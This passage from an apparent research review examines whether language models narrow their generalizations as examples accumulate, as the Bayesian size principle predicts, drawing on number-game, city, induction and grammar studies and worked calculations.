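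Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. When the models generated 25 coin flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more of them drifted out of that range. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. In some models, uncertainty also shrank too slowly as the data grew. They concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

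This rules out exact Bayesian inference in those models, which are now several generations old, but they could still narrow, because narrowing only requires the odds to move far enough in the right direction. A model that gave each example half the weight Bayesian inference requires would still favor powers of two by 19 to 1 after three examples.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models break the Bayesian rules, since reordering the same examples can change a prediction. They measure how much this reduces accuracy. After 256 coin flips, and with a little uniform guessing mixed in, the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models were only 0.02 and 0.01 bits worse than the Bayesian ones. In the example with lists, failing to narrow made predictions 0.8 bits worse.

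The match was worse with less data. When the smaller model continued pairs of related numbers, the extra loss was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100. Someone learning a norm may see only three or four violations. Coin flips also test how well a model estimates a frequency, which it could do well without ever choosing a narrow rule over a broad one.

Some of the drift may be temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. This is reassuring about long runs, but someone asking whether a rule covers a case usually wants only the first answer.

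Models also depart from the ideal in how they use the prior. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *The Direction of Ignorance* that models with little information fall back on how common each token is in general. They fitted this as a prior raised to a power λ, where λ = 1 gives the prior its full weight. λ fell as a passage became more informative and jumped back up when the researchers spliced in an unrelated passage. This is a prior over words rather than rules, but it can interfere with tests of narrowing. After a single example, a model may favor a number merely because it is more common in print.

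### What instruction tuning changes

The argument from prediction applies to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Most models that people use have had further training to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic checks approve of. This training rewards good answers, which needn't be typical samples of text.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78 percent of calls. They also measured the share of probability that the open model OLMo-2 put in the wrong place when asked to sample from a given distribution. This share was 0.24 for the base model and rose at each of the three later training stages, reaching 0.44. The base models they tested weren't reliable samplers either, but in all three model families the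 tuned version was worse on average.

This makes a tuned model's next number hard to interpret. If the model always continues 2, 16, 4 with 8, it may have narrowed to powers of two, or it may repeat one answer to any question that has several good ones.

Tuning can also weaken a model's use of examples. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks in which a model has to adapt to new information in the prompt, such as one person's opinions. Instruction tuning reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, it raised accuracy more often than it lowered it. The researchers suggest that tuned models may have strong priors that examples don't easily override. If such a prior favored narrow rules, the model would give narrow answers whatever the examples were.

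Tuning may mostly damage a model's probabilities. When predicting individual people's answers in the number game, the tuned models were slightly more accurate than the base models in all three families, but their probabilities were much worse in two of them. Jang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o could describe a distribution accurately in a single answer but couldn't sample from it. Asking a tuned model directly how likely 12 is to belong may therefore be a fairer test than watching which number it writes next. In Jang and colleagues' controlled tasks, though, the prompt stated the distribution, whereas a model that sees only 2, 16 and 4 has to work it out.

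## Do language models narrow their answers as examples accumulate?

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models, none newer than 2024. They told each model that a computer program had produced some numbers, such as 64 and 96, and asked whether it would also produce another, such as 49. This wording should favor narrowing, because it presents the examples as the program's output, while someone else supplies the number being tested.

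For comparison, Padmanabhan and colleagues used human data from Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016), who had 606 people play the number game with 255 sets of one to four numbers. For each set, an average of about 12 people judged whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged with it, and Padmanabhan and colleagues took the majority's answer. They compared these answers with 33 arithmetic rules, such as primes, multiples of 6 and numbers ending in 3. They kept only the 146 sets that fit at least two rules, because a set that fits only one can't be used to test for a preference for the smaller rule.

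The researchers also built a version with cities, because models might have learned more about cities than about arithmetic. It uses 500 cities that often appear in web text and 18 candidate rules, such as cities in Europe (116 of the 500), national capitals (144) and cities in the Northern Hemisphere (449). They wrote 50 sets of four cities and also tested the first one, two and three cities of each set, which left 181 sets that fit at least two rules. The city sets grow one example at a time, unlike the number sets, where sets of different sizes are unrelated. There are no human judgments for the cities.

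### Measuring the fit to the smallest rule

One set in the number game is 93, 43, 83 and 53. It fits two of the 33 rules, "odd numbers", with 50 members, and "numbers ending in 3", with 10. ("Primes" is ruled out because 93 is 3 times 31.) Under strong sampling, each example favors the smaller rule by 5 to 1, and the four together favor it by 625 to 1. With equal priors, the probability that 15 belongs is then about 0.002.

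People's answers for this set closely matched "numbers ending in 3". GPT-4o's answers to the plain question did not, although it made no mistakes when asked separately which numbers are odd and which end in 3.

To measure such matches, the researchers used the F1 score, which compares the numbers that got a "yes" with the numbers a rule covers:

F1 = 2 × (numbers in the rule that got a "yes") / (all numbers that got a "yes" + size of the rule)

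The table works this out for four ways of answering about 93, 43, 83 and 53.

| Numbers that get a "yes" | Fit to "ending in 3" | Fit to "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| the 10 that end in 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| all 50 odd numbers | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| all 100 numbers | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| only the four examples | 0.57 | 0.15 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues report how often the smallest rule fit best and how well it fit on average. If a model narrows its answers as examples accumulate, both figures should rise.

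A model can appear to narrow its answers without ever having generalized, as the last row of the table shows. A model that accepted only the examples themselves would always fit the smaller rule better, and its score would rise from 0.18 after one example to 0.57 after four.

Yes-or-no answers also miss some narrowing. After 93 alone, three rules fit, since 93 is also a multiple of 3. A Bayesian learner with equal priors gives "numbers ending in 3" a probability of 0.67, so it accepts those ten numbers and rejects the rest. After four examples the probability is 0.998, but the answers are the same. This is why the paper's Bayesian model almost always matches the smallest rule, even for small sets.

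### Results with the plain question

For both numbers and cities, the models' answers to the plain question fit the smallest rule poorly, and the fit mostly didn't improve with more examples. In most cases they did no better than random answers or a constant "yes". GPT-4o's answers looked like those baselines after one or two examples and fit the smallest rule slightly better after three or four. People moved strongly towards the smallest rule as the sets grew, though not as strongly as the Bayesian model.

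Padmanabhan and colleagues comment that the models answered "yes" most of the time, but their own counts are more varied. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for the plain question, a prompt with worked examples, and a prompt that lists each item's properties.

| | Numbers: plain | Numbers: worked examples | Numbers: properties | Cities: plain | Cities: worked examples | Cities: properties |
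|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52 | 78 | 79 | 40 | 46 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85 | 59 | 23 | 76 | 98 | 30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 12 | 68 | 56 | 44 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 38 | 7 | 42 | 51 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 11 | 25 | 85 | 21 | 30 |

People said "yes" to 24 percent of the numbers. The Bayesian model output "yes" for 12 percent of the numbers and 23 percent of the cities.

This measure can fail to detect narrowing when a model is biased towards "yes". Suppose a model accepts every number ending in 3 and five-sixths of the others, for an overall rate of 85 percent, the same as Llama-3-8B's. The examples have influenced it, but its answers score 0.64 for fit with "odd" and only 0.21 for "ending in 3", so it is counted as preferring the broad rule. A fairer measure would compare how often a model accepts numbers that fit the narrow rule with how often it accepts numbers that fit only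 the broad one. Xu and Tenenbaum made this kind of comparison between the Dalmatians and the other dogs.

This bias could explain part of the result for Llama-3-8B, and for GPT-4o with cities. It can't explain GPT-4o's answers about numbers, since 34 percent isn't far above the human figure. It also can't explain why GPT-3.5 fit poorly, since GPT-3.5 had the opposite bias.

### Do the models lack knowledge or candidate rules?

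A model can't narrow its answers to multiples of 6 if it can't identify them. The researchers therefore asked each model about every property directly and again scored the answers with F1.

| | Single numbers | Sets of numbers | Single cities | Sets of cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
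| GPT-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Lack of knowledge could plausibly explain Mistral-7B's results with numbers, but all five models knew the cities well and still didn't narrow their answers. The researchers also found no relation between what a model knew and how much it narrowed. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't retrieve the candidate rules when they answer.

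That conclusion is mostly fair, but GPT-4o scored only 0.78 on questions about whole sets, such as whether 16 and 32 are both divisible by 4, even though it knew the properties of single numbers almost perfectly. This matters because a model has to work out which rules fit all the examples in order to narrow its answers, and GPT-4o sometimes got this wrong even when the question named the rule.

To test their explanation, the researchers added the relevant properties of each example and of the number in question to the prompt. When the examples were 64 and 96, the prompt listed the properties of 64 (even, a perfect square, a power of 2 and so on), 96 and 49 before asking about 49.

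With these lists, GPT-4o's answers to the number game came close to people's on both measures. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B narrowed their answers substantially for cities but less for numbers, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern. GPT-3.5's answers strongly favored the smallest rule, but its average fit rose only a little for numbers and not at all for cities. Since it answered "yes" to only 6 or 7 percent of the items, it may have been rejecting almost everything instead of working out a narrow rule.

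### What the listed properties change

The lists supply the candidate rules and also show which of them the new number fits. A model could therefore answer without comparing rules, by finding the properties that all the examples share and saying "yes" only if the new number has every one of them.

For the set 93, 43, 83 and 53, this shortcut produces what looks like narrowing. After 93 alone, the listed properties are being odd, ending in 3 and being divisible by 3, so the model would accept only 3, 33, 63 and 93. Those answers fit "numbers ending in 3" with a score of 0.57. Adding 43 removes divisibility by 3 from the shared properties, so the model would accept all ten numbers that end in 3, and the score would rise to 1. The score rises because the model accepts more numbers, and the sizes of the rules have no effect.

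The two explanations make different predictions when examples are added but the shared properties stay the same. The sets {93, 43} and {93, 43, 83, 53} both share only "odd" and "ending in 3", so a model that matches properties would treat them alike. Under the size principle, the odds for the smaller rule are 25 to 1 for the first set and 625 to 1 for the second. An experimenter could ask for probabilities instead of "yes" or "no" and see whether the extra examples make a difference. The experimenter could also tell the model in some trials that the user had picked the numbers and the program had only confirmed them. That should remove the narrowing in a Bayesian learner, but it wouldn't affect property matching.

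GPT-4o's improvement therefore only partly supports the researchers' explanation. It shows that GPT-4o can answer as people do when it is given the properties, but not that it weighs rules by their size.

### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

The prompt with worked examples was meant to encourage step-by-step reasoning. One example lists 36, 21, 75 and 84 and asks whether 24 fits. The sample answer is "yes", because the program seems to produce multiples of 3. With this prompt, GPT-4o narrowed its answers much as it did with the property lists. The smaller models improved less reliably, and with numbers, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B sometimes did no better than random answers.

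In the number prompt, the worked examples don't show a preference for small rules, because each fits only one of the 33 rules. The city prompt is less neutral. In one of its worked examples, the program has produced Beijing, Riyadh, Karachi and Phnom Penh, and the question is whether it would also produce Madrid. The four cities are all in Asia, which has 111 of the 500 cities, but they are also in the Northern Hemisphere, which has 449 and includes Madrid. The sample answer rejects Madrid because it isn't in Asia. A language model could learn from this example to choose the narrower rule, even if it had no such tendency before.

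The worked answers also begin with "yes" or "no" and give the reason afterwards. A language model writes one token at a time, so a model that copies this format answers before it writes any reasoning. The reasoning can't improve the answer, which may be one reason the prompt helped so little. The experiment provides little evidence about reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

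### People don't always pick the smallest rule either

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, reanalyzed Bigelow and Piantadosi's data and found systematic differences between people and the Bayesian model. One set of examples was 66 and 78, which are both multiples of 6. There are 16 multiples of 6 up to 100, so the two examples favor that rule over "even numbers" by almost 10 to 1. The Bayesian model gave "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53, but people largely missed it or didn't find it compelling. A model that answered like these people would count as failing to narrow under Padmanabhan and colleagues' measure.

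The Bayesian model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.66 across 51 sets that Lake and colleagues held back for testing. Giving each of the model's 5,084 hypotheses its own prior, fitted to other human judgments, raised the correlation only to 0.67. Fitting the likelihoods as well raised it to 0.78. Different priors alone therefore don't seem to explain why people's judgments differ from the model's predictions.

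A small transformer made the best predictions, with a correlation of 0.81. Lake and colleagues first trained it to imitate the Bayesian model on 100,000 artificial rounds of the number game, and then trained it on people's answers. The second stage greatly increased the influence of last digits and of whether numbers were odd or even. This suggests that 93, 43, 83 and 53 is an easy set for people, because its narrow rule is that the numbers end in 3.

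After the first stage of that training, the transformer's predictions for the held-out sets correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.997. A transformer trained on suitable examples can therefore learn to narrow almost exactly as the size principle predicts. If a larger model such as GPT-4o doesn't narrow in response to a plain question, the transformer architecture isn't the reason.

### When another example should weaken a conclusion

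People sometimes find a conclusion less convincing after they hear more evidence for it. If tigers have some unfamiliar property, perhaps all mammals do. If tigers and lions both have it, it may be specific to big cats. Suppose there are 5 kinds of big cat among 50 kinds of mammal. Under strong sampling, with equal priors on "all big cats" and "all mammals", the probability that all mammals have the property is 0.09 after the tiger example and 0.01 after the lion example is added.

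In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 110 people pairs of inductive arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, and asked which argument in each pair was stronger. GPT-4 agreed with people on many of the pairs but differed on one type. In the paper's example of that type, one argument concludes that bees have a property because flies do, and the other because flies and orangutans do. People tend to prefer the argument without the orangutan. For pairs of this type, GPT-4 strongly preferred the longer argument in all three domains, and it often explained that more examples should strengthen a conclusion.

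Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may fail to reason about how somebody chose the examples. A person trying to show that bees have the property would have no reason to mention orangutans. But unlike the tiger and the lion, the pairs they tested add an example from outside the original category, such as an insect in an argument about birds. The added example therefore calls for a broader rule.

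In this situation, the size principle can favor GPT-4's answer. Suppose the only candidate categories are flies, insects and animals. When the fly is the only example, the property might belong only to flies. Adding the orangutan rules out flies and insects, so the property must belong to animals, which include bees. To explain people's preference, a Bayesian account needs a further assumption, such as that the speaker is being helpful or that properties can cut across the usual categories. GPT-4's disagreement with people is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't narrow its answers as examples accumulate.

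Another comparison in the same experiment is closer to the suspicious coincidence, and GPT-4 did better on it. A hippo and a hamster should support a conclusion about all mammals more than a hippo and a rhino, which also fit the much smaller category of large mammals. GPT-4 reliably preferred the varied examples for mammals and birds, while people showed no reliable preference for them in any domain. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before it answered, which may have helped. But a general belief that varied evidence is better would produce the same preference. The comparison also doesn't test what happens as examples accumulate, because both arguments have two examples.

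### When the model chooses its own examples

Narrowing is sometimes the wrong response. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), 12 language models played a game in which they tried to discover a hidden rule about sets of three items by proposing new sets and learning whether each one fit. A player who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and proposes 8, 10 and 12 will be told "yes" even if the real rule is "any increasing numbers". Because the player picked the numbers, this is weak sampling, and the confirmation doesn't favor the narrower rule. To tell the two rules apart, the player has to propose a set that the narrower rule excludes, such as 3, 10 and 50.

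Reasoning models were generally better than ordinary instruction-tuned models at testing and revising guesses that were too narrow, but none came close to optimal play. Settling on a narrow rule would help in the number game but would be a mistake in this task, so a model needs to take into account where its examples came from.

### Do models learn from what never occurs?

Grammar offers another test of whether models treat missing cases as evidence. English speakers say "the sleeping cat" and "the cat is asleep", but they avoid "the asleep cat", although nobody teaches them to. A common explanation is statistical preemption, in which people keep hearing one form where the other would have served and conclude that the other isn't acceptable. Suppose one grammar allows "asleep" only after a verb, and a broader one also allows it before a noun, with both positions equally likely. Each time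 a learner hears "the cat is asleep", the odds in favor of the narrower grammar double. Starting from even odds, they reach 1,024 to 1 after ten sentences.

*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models extend this restriction to new words. It asked models to choose between sentences such as "The asneld cat purred" and "The cat that was asneld purred", and did the same with made-up words that, unlike "asneld", don't resemble "asleep", such as "blelming". The table gives the percentage of choices that put the word before the noun. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg. People in that experiment produced sentences instead of choosing between them, so only the difference between the two kinds of word can be compared between people and models.

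| | Real words like "asleep" | Real words like "sleeping" | New words like "asneld" | New words like "blelming" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 95 | 75 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5 | 97.5 | 80 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5 | 97.5 | 70 | 57.5 |

All three models put real words like "asleep" before a noun less often than words like "sleeping". The difference was 72.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4, compared with 58 for people. With new words, people still showed a difference of 26 points, but the models' preferences nearly disappeared or slightly reversed. GPT-5.4's 10-point reversal amounts to only four of the 40 sentences, so it is better read as no preference. The models could still distinguish the two classes of new words, because they sorted words like "asneld" and "blelming" almost perfectly when asked directly.

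Bonial and colleagues conclude that current models don't use negative evidence as people do, and argue that next-token prediction gives no direct signal about forms that never occur. That argument is too strong, because log loss penalizes any probability a model gives to such forms, such as "the asleep cat". The results for real words also show that the models learned at least part of the restriction.

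The models failed to extend the restriction to a new word. Each new word appeared only in the sentences being compared, so the models had no examples from which to learn that "asneld" never comes before a noun. They would have had to rely on an expectation about the whole class, which makes this more like a test of an overhypothesis than of narrowing from examples. In another of Boyd and Goldberg's experiments, people more strongly avoided putting a new word before a noun after hearing it once or twice in the competing position. Bonial and colleagues gave the models no such examples.

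Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, tested the effect of missing forms by changing the training text. They trained small models on about 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. The models learned to prefer correct sentences like "Mom made the baby laugh" to incorrect ones like "Mom laughed the baby". They then trained new models without the "made the baby laugh" type of sentence for a given verb, and compared them with models trained without an equal number of other sentences containing that verb.

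Removing the correct form, "Mom made the baby laugh", lowered the probability the models gave to "Mom laughed the baby". If the correct form counted as evidence against the incorrect one, which is called preemption, that probability should have risen. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a link between the two forms from verbs such as "boil", which allow both "she boiled the water" and "she got the water to boil". Sentences like "Mom made the baby laugh" would then suggest that "laugh" works like "boil". When the researchers removed the "made the baby laugh" pattern for all verbs at once, they found weak evidence of preemption.

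These models had only 115 million parameters, and for some verbs there was little evidence to remove. "Smile", for instance, appeared in the correct pattern just 15 times. But the result shows how an example can have the opposite effect from what the size principle predicts. If a model has learned that two kinds of case usually go together, seeing only one can make it expect the other.

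## Which part of the Bayesian learner do language models lack?

A Bayesian learner that narrows its generalizations has a list of candidate rules, a prior over them, a likelihood that favors rules that cover fewer cases, and a step that averages over the rules to make predictions. A language model that doesn't generalize as people do could lack any of these parts. To look for the missing one, researchers can remove parts from a Bayesian model and check which reduced version best matches the language model's answers.

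Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, did this with o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. They used the same human data on the number game as Padmanabhan and colleagues, but kept all 255 sets of examples. For each set, they asked o1-mini ten times about every number from 1 to 100, with a prompt that encouraged a direct "yes" or "no", and recorded how often the answer was "yes" for each number.

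Their Bayesian model resembles Tenenbaum's. Its hypotheses are arithmetic rules and all unbroken ranges of numbers, and a weight λ (0.5 in the baseline version) sets the rules' share of the prior. The researchers compared patterns of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

### One example against four

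After a single example such as 15, people accepted some nearby numbers and some numbers with a shared arithmetic property, while o1-mini mostly accepted only the example itself. After 70 and 15, both people and o1-mini found a rule that fits the two examples. After 10 and 3, people relied more on closeness, and their "yes" answers fell off gradually with distance from the examples. o1-mini's answers showed little of this gradual decline.

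With more examples, o1-mini's answers moved closer to the baseline Bayesian model's, and by four examples they were about as close as people's were. The distance between people's answers and the Bayesian model's hardly changed with the number of examples.

Bazigaran and Sohn then adjusted λ to fit each set of answers. The best value was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. A learner that puts a weight of 0.9 on rules can still conclude that several numbers close together come from a range, but with a weight of 1, ranges have no prior probability, so no number of examples can make the learner choose one.

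### Removing size, averaging and the prior

The researchers also built three reduced versions of the model. One leaves out the size principle, so every hypothesis that fits the examples has the same likelihood. Another keeps the prior and the size principle but uses only the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over hypotheses. The third, the maximum-likelihood version, also drops the prior and uses the hypothesis that gives the examples the highest probability.

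A calculation that is not in the paper shows how differently these versions behave after the single example 15. It assumes 33 arithmetic rules and all 5,050 ranges, and each group gets half the prior, divided equally among its members.

| Version | Probability that 16 belongs | 25 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Without size | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Without averaging | 0 | 1 | 0 |
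| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without averaging, the model selects "numbers ending in 5". The maximum-likelihood version selects the range that contains only 15, because the paper counts a single number as a range. The full model gives that range a probability of only about 0.01, since the prior spreads half its weight over thousands of ranges.

The next table gives the average divergence between each version and the actual answers. Lower numbers mean a better match.

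| Version | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without size | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Without averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

People's answers are close to the version without size and far from both versions that commit to one hypothesis. o1-mini's answers are furthest from the version without size and closest to the maximum-likelihood version, mainly because that version matches them much better after one example.

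The paper describes the reduced versions as "fixed-parameter" but doesn't give the parameter values, so the result for people can be read two ways. If the versions use the baseline values, removing size improved the match, from 0.36 to 0.33. If they use the fitted values, removing size made the match worse, from 0.30 to 0.33. The results for o1-mini are less ambiguous, because removing size made the match worse and maximum likelihood made it better with either set of values.

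### Do people need the size principle here?

On either reading, the size principle makes little difference to how well the model matches people. This dataset is a poor test of the principle, though, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the strong narrowing in the experiments with Dalmatians. New examples often eliminate broad or narrow rules directly. For instance, 15 fits four of the 33 arithmetic rules, but 15 and 70 together fit only "multiples of 5", so a learner who ignores size would also choose that rule. Of the 255 sets, 109 fit fewer than two arithmetic rules. A better test would add examples that don't eliminate any of the remaining rules.

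People also seem to narrow less than the full model predicts for some of these sets. After the examples 8, 80 and 48, the size principle favors multiples of 8 over even numbers by about 72 to 1. Lake and colleagues found that the Bayesian model gave multiples of 8 a probability of 0.89, while people's answers also fit "even numbers" and "numbers ending in 8", and people accepted all the numbers in the 80s.

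The human results are also weaker evidence for averaging than they look. The researchers compared the model with the share of people who said "yes". If half the people had settled on one rule and half on another, that share would look like the answer of a single learner who averaged over both. Testing whether individuals average would require asking each person how confident they are.

### Does o1-mini have no prior?

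The match with maximum likelihood suggests that o1-mini applies the size principle but lacks a prior. Likelihood alone always favors the set that contains only the examples, and after one example o1-mini behaves as if it had chosen that set. Bazigaran and Sohn suggest that it may not consider several hypotheses at once.

But even the maximum-likelihood version has a prior of sorts, because it can choose only from the listed rules and ranges, which don't include the set {15, 70}. A learner with no prior at all would accept only those two numbers. Since o1-mini found a rule instead, it must have some prior about which sets are natural.

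Caution in answering could also explain the results. Suppose a learner has the full model's beliefs but says "yes" only to numbers that it thinks are at least 75 percent likely to belong. After 15, it accepts only 15, because the next most likely number, 25, has a probability of 0.71. After 15 and 70, "multiples of 5" has a probability of 0.83, so the learner accepts only multiples of 5. This learner has every part of the Bayesian model, yet it generalizes from two examples but not from one. Researchers could distinguish it from a learner without a prior by asking o1-mini for probabilities.

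In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 language models 258 psychology experiments and found that repeated answers from one model vary much less than answers from different people. Of the models they compared, GPT-5.2 came closest, with 72 percent of the human variability, while Claude Opus had 10 percent. On text experiments, the median divergence between Gemini 3.1 Pro's repeated answers and people's answers was 0.29. It fell to 0.11 when the researchers asked Gemini to predict how people's answers would be distributed.

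Some of the difference between o1-mini and people may therefore come from the method. Consistent answers also look more like the output of a model that commits to one hypothesis than of one that averages over several. This can't fully explain why maximum likelihood matched o1-mini best, because the version without averaging also commits to one hypothesis and matched it less well.

Researchers can look for a model's prior more directly by asking it a question without giving it useful evidence. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) asked small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models how many places a cipher had shifted each letter of a text. The texts were random letters, so they gave no reason to prefer any of the 26 possible shifts. Each model still favored some shifts, and the pattern differed between models. These preferences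 concern ciphers, but the same approach could measure which number rules a model expects before it sees an example.

### Too broad or too narrow?

o1-mini's reluctance to go beyond one example seems to contradict the finding by Padmanabhan and colleagues that models answered "yes" too often. Much of the conflict disappears once the models are separated. In their tests with the plain question, Llama-3-8B accepted most numbers, but GPT-3.5 rejected nearly all of them.

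Bazigaran and Sohn's results for other models vary in the same way. Llama-3-8B often accepted either nearly every number or none when they set its temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero. DeepSeek-V3 rarely went beyond the examples. Their main text lists GPT-4o, but their appendix shows GPT-4o-mini, which generalized somewhat. None of these models was as systematic as o1-mini. Llama-3-8B was therefore too broad in both studies.

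A low score on these measures also doesn't show whether a model generalizes too broadly or too narrowly. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' evaluation, after the single example 15, a model that accepts all 100 numbers gets the same F1 score as a model that accepts only the number 15.

The two studies also differ in what counts as the smallest hypothesis. Padmanabhan and colleagues considered only arithmetic rules, so accepting 15 alone counts as a failure to follow the size principle. The same answer counts as following the principle without a prior in Bazigaran and Sohn's study, which included ranges.

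The prompts also differ. Padmanabhan and colleagues took one answer to each question, while Bazigaran and Sohn averaged ten. Nobody has yet run both sets of prompts on the same models and scored the answers both ways, so it's unclear how much the wording contributed.

Newer models can be too broad for a different reason. Wu and colleagues describe a trial in which the examples were 15, 39 and 35. Only 2 of 11 people thought 41 was likely to come next, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered "yes" in all ten runs. Their explanation was that all four numbers are odd.

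A maximum-likelihood learner would have answered "no". The range from 15 to 39 has 25 members and the set of odd numbers has 50, so the three examples favor the range by 8 to 1. On this trial, the newer models behave like learners that consider arithmetic rules but not ranges, and o1-mini's fitted weight of 1 suggests the same.

Their answer isn't necessarily wrong. The full Bayesian model with half its prior on ranges gives 41 a probability of about 0.9, because most of the plausible ranges extend a little past 39. The people in this trial were more cautious than that model. Wu and colleagues chose the trial because it showed a large disagreement, so it doesn't indicate how often newer models differ from people.

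### Combining a language model with Bayesian weights

Some researchers add the Bayesian parts outside the language model. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) used a language model, OpenAI's Codex, only to suggest rules. Codex saw the examples, described possible rules in English, and then translated each description into a short program. Running each program on the numbers from 1 to 100 showed which numbers the rule covers.

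A separate calculation weighed the suggestions by a prior and a likelihood. For a rule C that covers |C| numbers, the likelihood of an example x is:

p(x | C) = (1 − ε)/|C| + ε/100 if x is in C, and ε/100 otherwise

The small number ε allows for an occasional example that has nothing to do with the rule. Otherwise, the formula is the size principle, so the calculation favors the smaller of two suggested rules even if Codex had no preference between them.

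Ellis tried two priors, one based on the probability another language model assigned to each English description and one with weights he tuned to human judgments. With 50 to 100 suggestions, the first prior gave a decent match to the ratings from Tenenbaum's eight participants, and the tuned prior gave a very close one. When Ellis asked GPT-4 directly about each number, its answers were clearly different from people's.

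The tuned result needs some caution because Ellis left out the judgment he was predicting when he tuned the prior, but apparently not people's judgments of other numbers for the same examples. His main comparisons show that a language model can supply a useful list of candidates, and that weighing the candidates brings the answers closer to people's. But these comparisons varied the prior and the source of the candidates while keeping the size term, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from size.

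The match was poor when the language model suggested rules without seeing the examples, because there are too many possible rules to guess the right ones. Writing the rules as programs from the start, instead of in English, also made the match worse. English descriptions seem to act as a prior by favoring the kinds of rule that people find natural.

A later system by the same group leaves out the size term. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 suggest rules and revise them as each new example arrived. In their number task, the prior favors short descriptions, and each extra word makes a rule about 2.7 times less probable. The likelihood depends only on whether a rule fits the examples.

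The order of the examples affected this system's answers as it does people's. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to infer "numbers around 30" and keep that answer even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end instead, they tend to infer multiples of 3 and ignore 31. The system made the same error because it tracks only a limited number of rules at once. Lowering that limit also reproduced the stronger effect of order in people who had to memorize other numbers during the task.

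So a model can match some human judgments about numbers without the size principle. But the experiment varied the order of the examples, and a test of narrowing would vary their number. For 2, 16 and 4, this likelihood is the same for "even numbers" and "powers of two", and the prior favors "even numbers" because it is a word shorter. More powers of two wouldn't change that. The system could still narrow if GPT-4 stopped suggesting "even numbers" once it was given enough powers of two. The size principle would then operate through GPT-4's suggestions rather than through the formula.

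### Do models favor simple rules?

A preference for simple rules could serve as the prior that stops a learner from merely repeating its examples. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, tested whether models learn simple concepts more easily. They invented the word "bnik" and gave each model ten cases where it applied and ten where it didn't. Under one possible meaning, Alice has bnik of the apples if she has 10 of 15, but not if she has 3 of 10. The model then had to label a new case.

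The researchers measured complexity by counting the operations in the shortest formula for a concept. "Less than 5" needs one operation, and "between 5 and 10" needs three. As the count rose from one to five, average accuracy fell from 90 to 74 percent for Qwen2-72B, the largest model they tested, and from 83 to 66 percent for Gemma 2-9B. The other two models showed the same trend.

They interpret this as a bias towards simplicity like the one in people. But complex formulas may simply be harder for the models to apply. Deora and colleagues tested preference more clearly by giving GPT-4 examples that fit both a simple rule and a complex one. The negative cases in the formula experiment also make it a weak test of the size principle, since a model can often use them to rule out a broad concept directly.

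Sun and Saparov's results are more relevant to the problem of repeating the examples. In a puzzle like theirs, a model might learn that Amy, Sally and Polly are all cats and that all three are cute. The simplest explanation is that all cats are cute. A common error was to offer the observations as hypotheses, such as "Amy is cute". Like o1-mini's response to a single number, such a hypothesis fits perfectly but covers nothing new.

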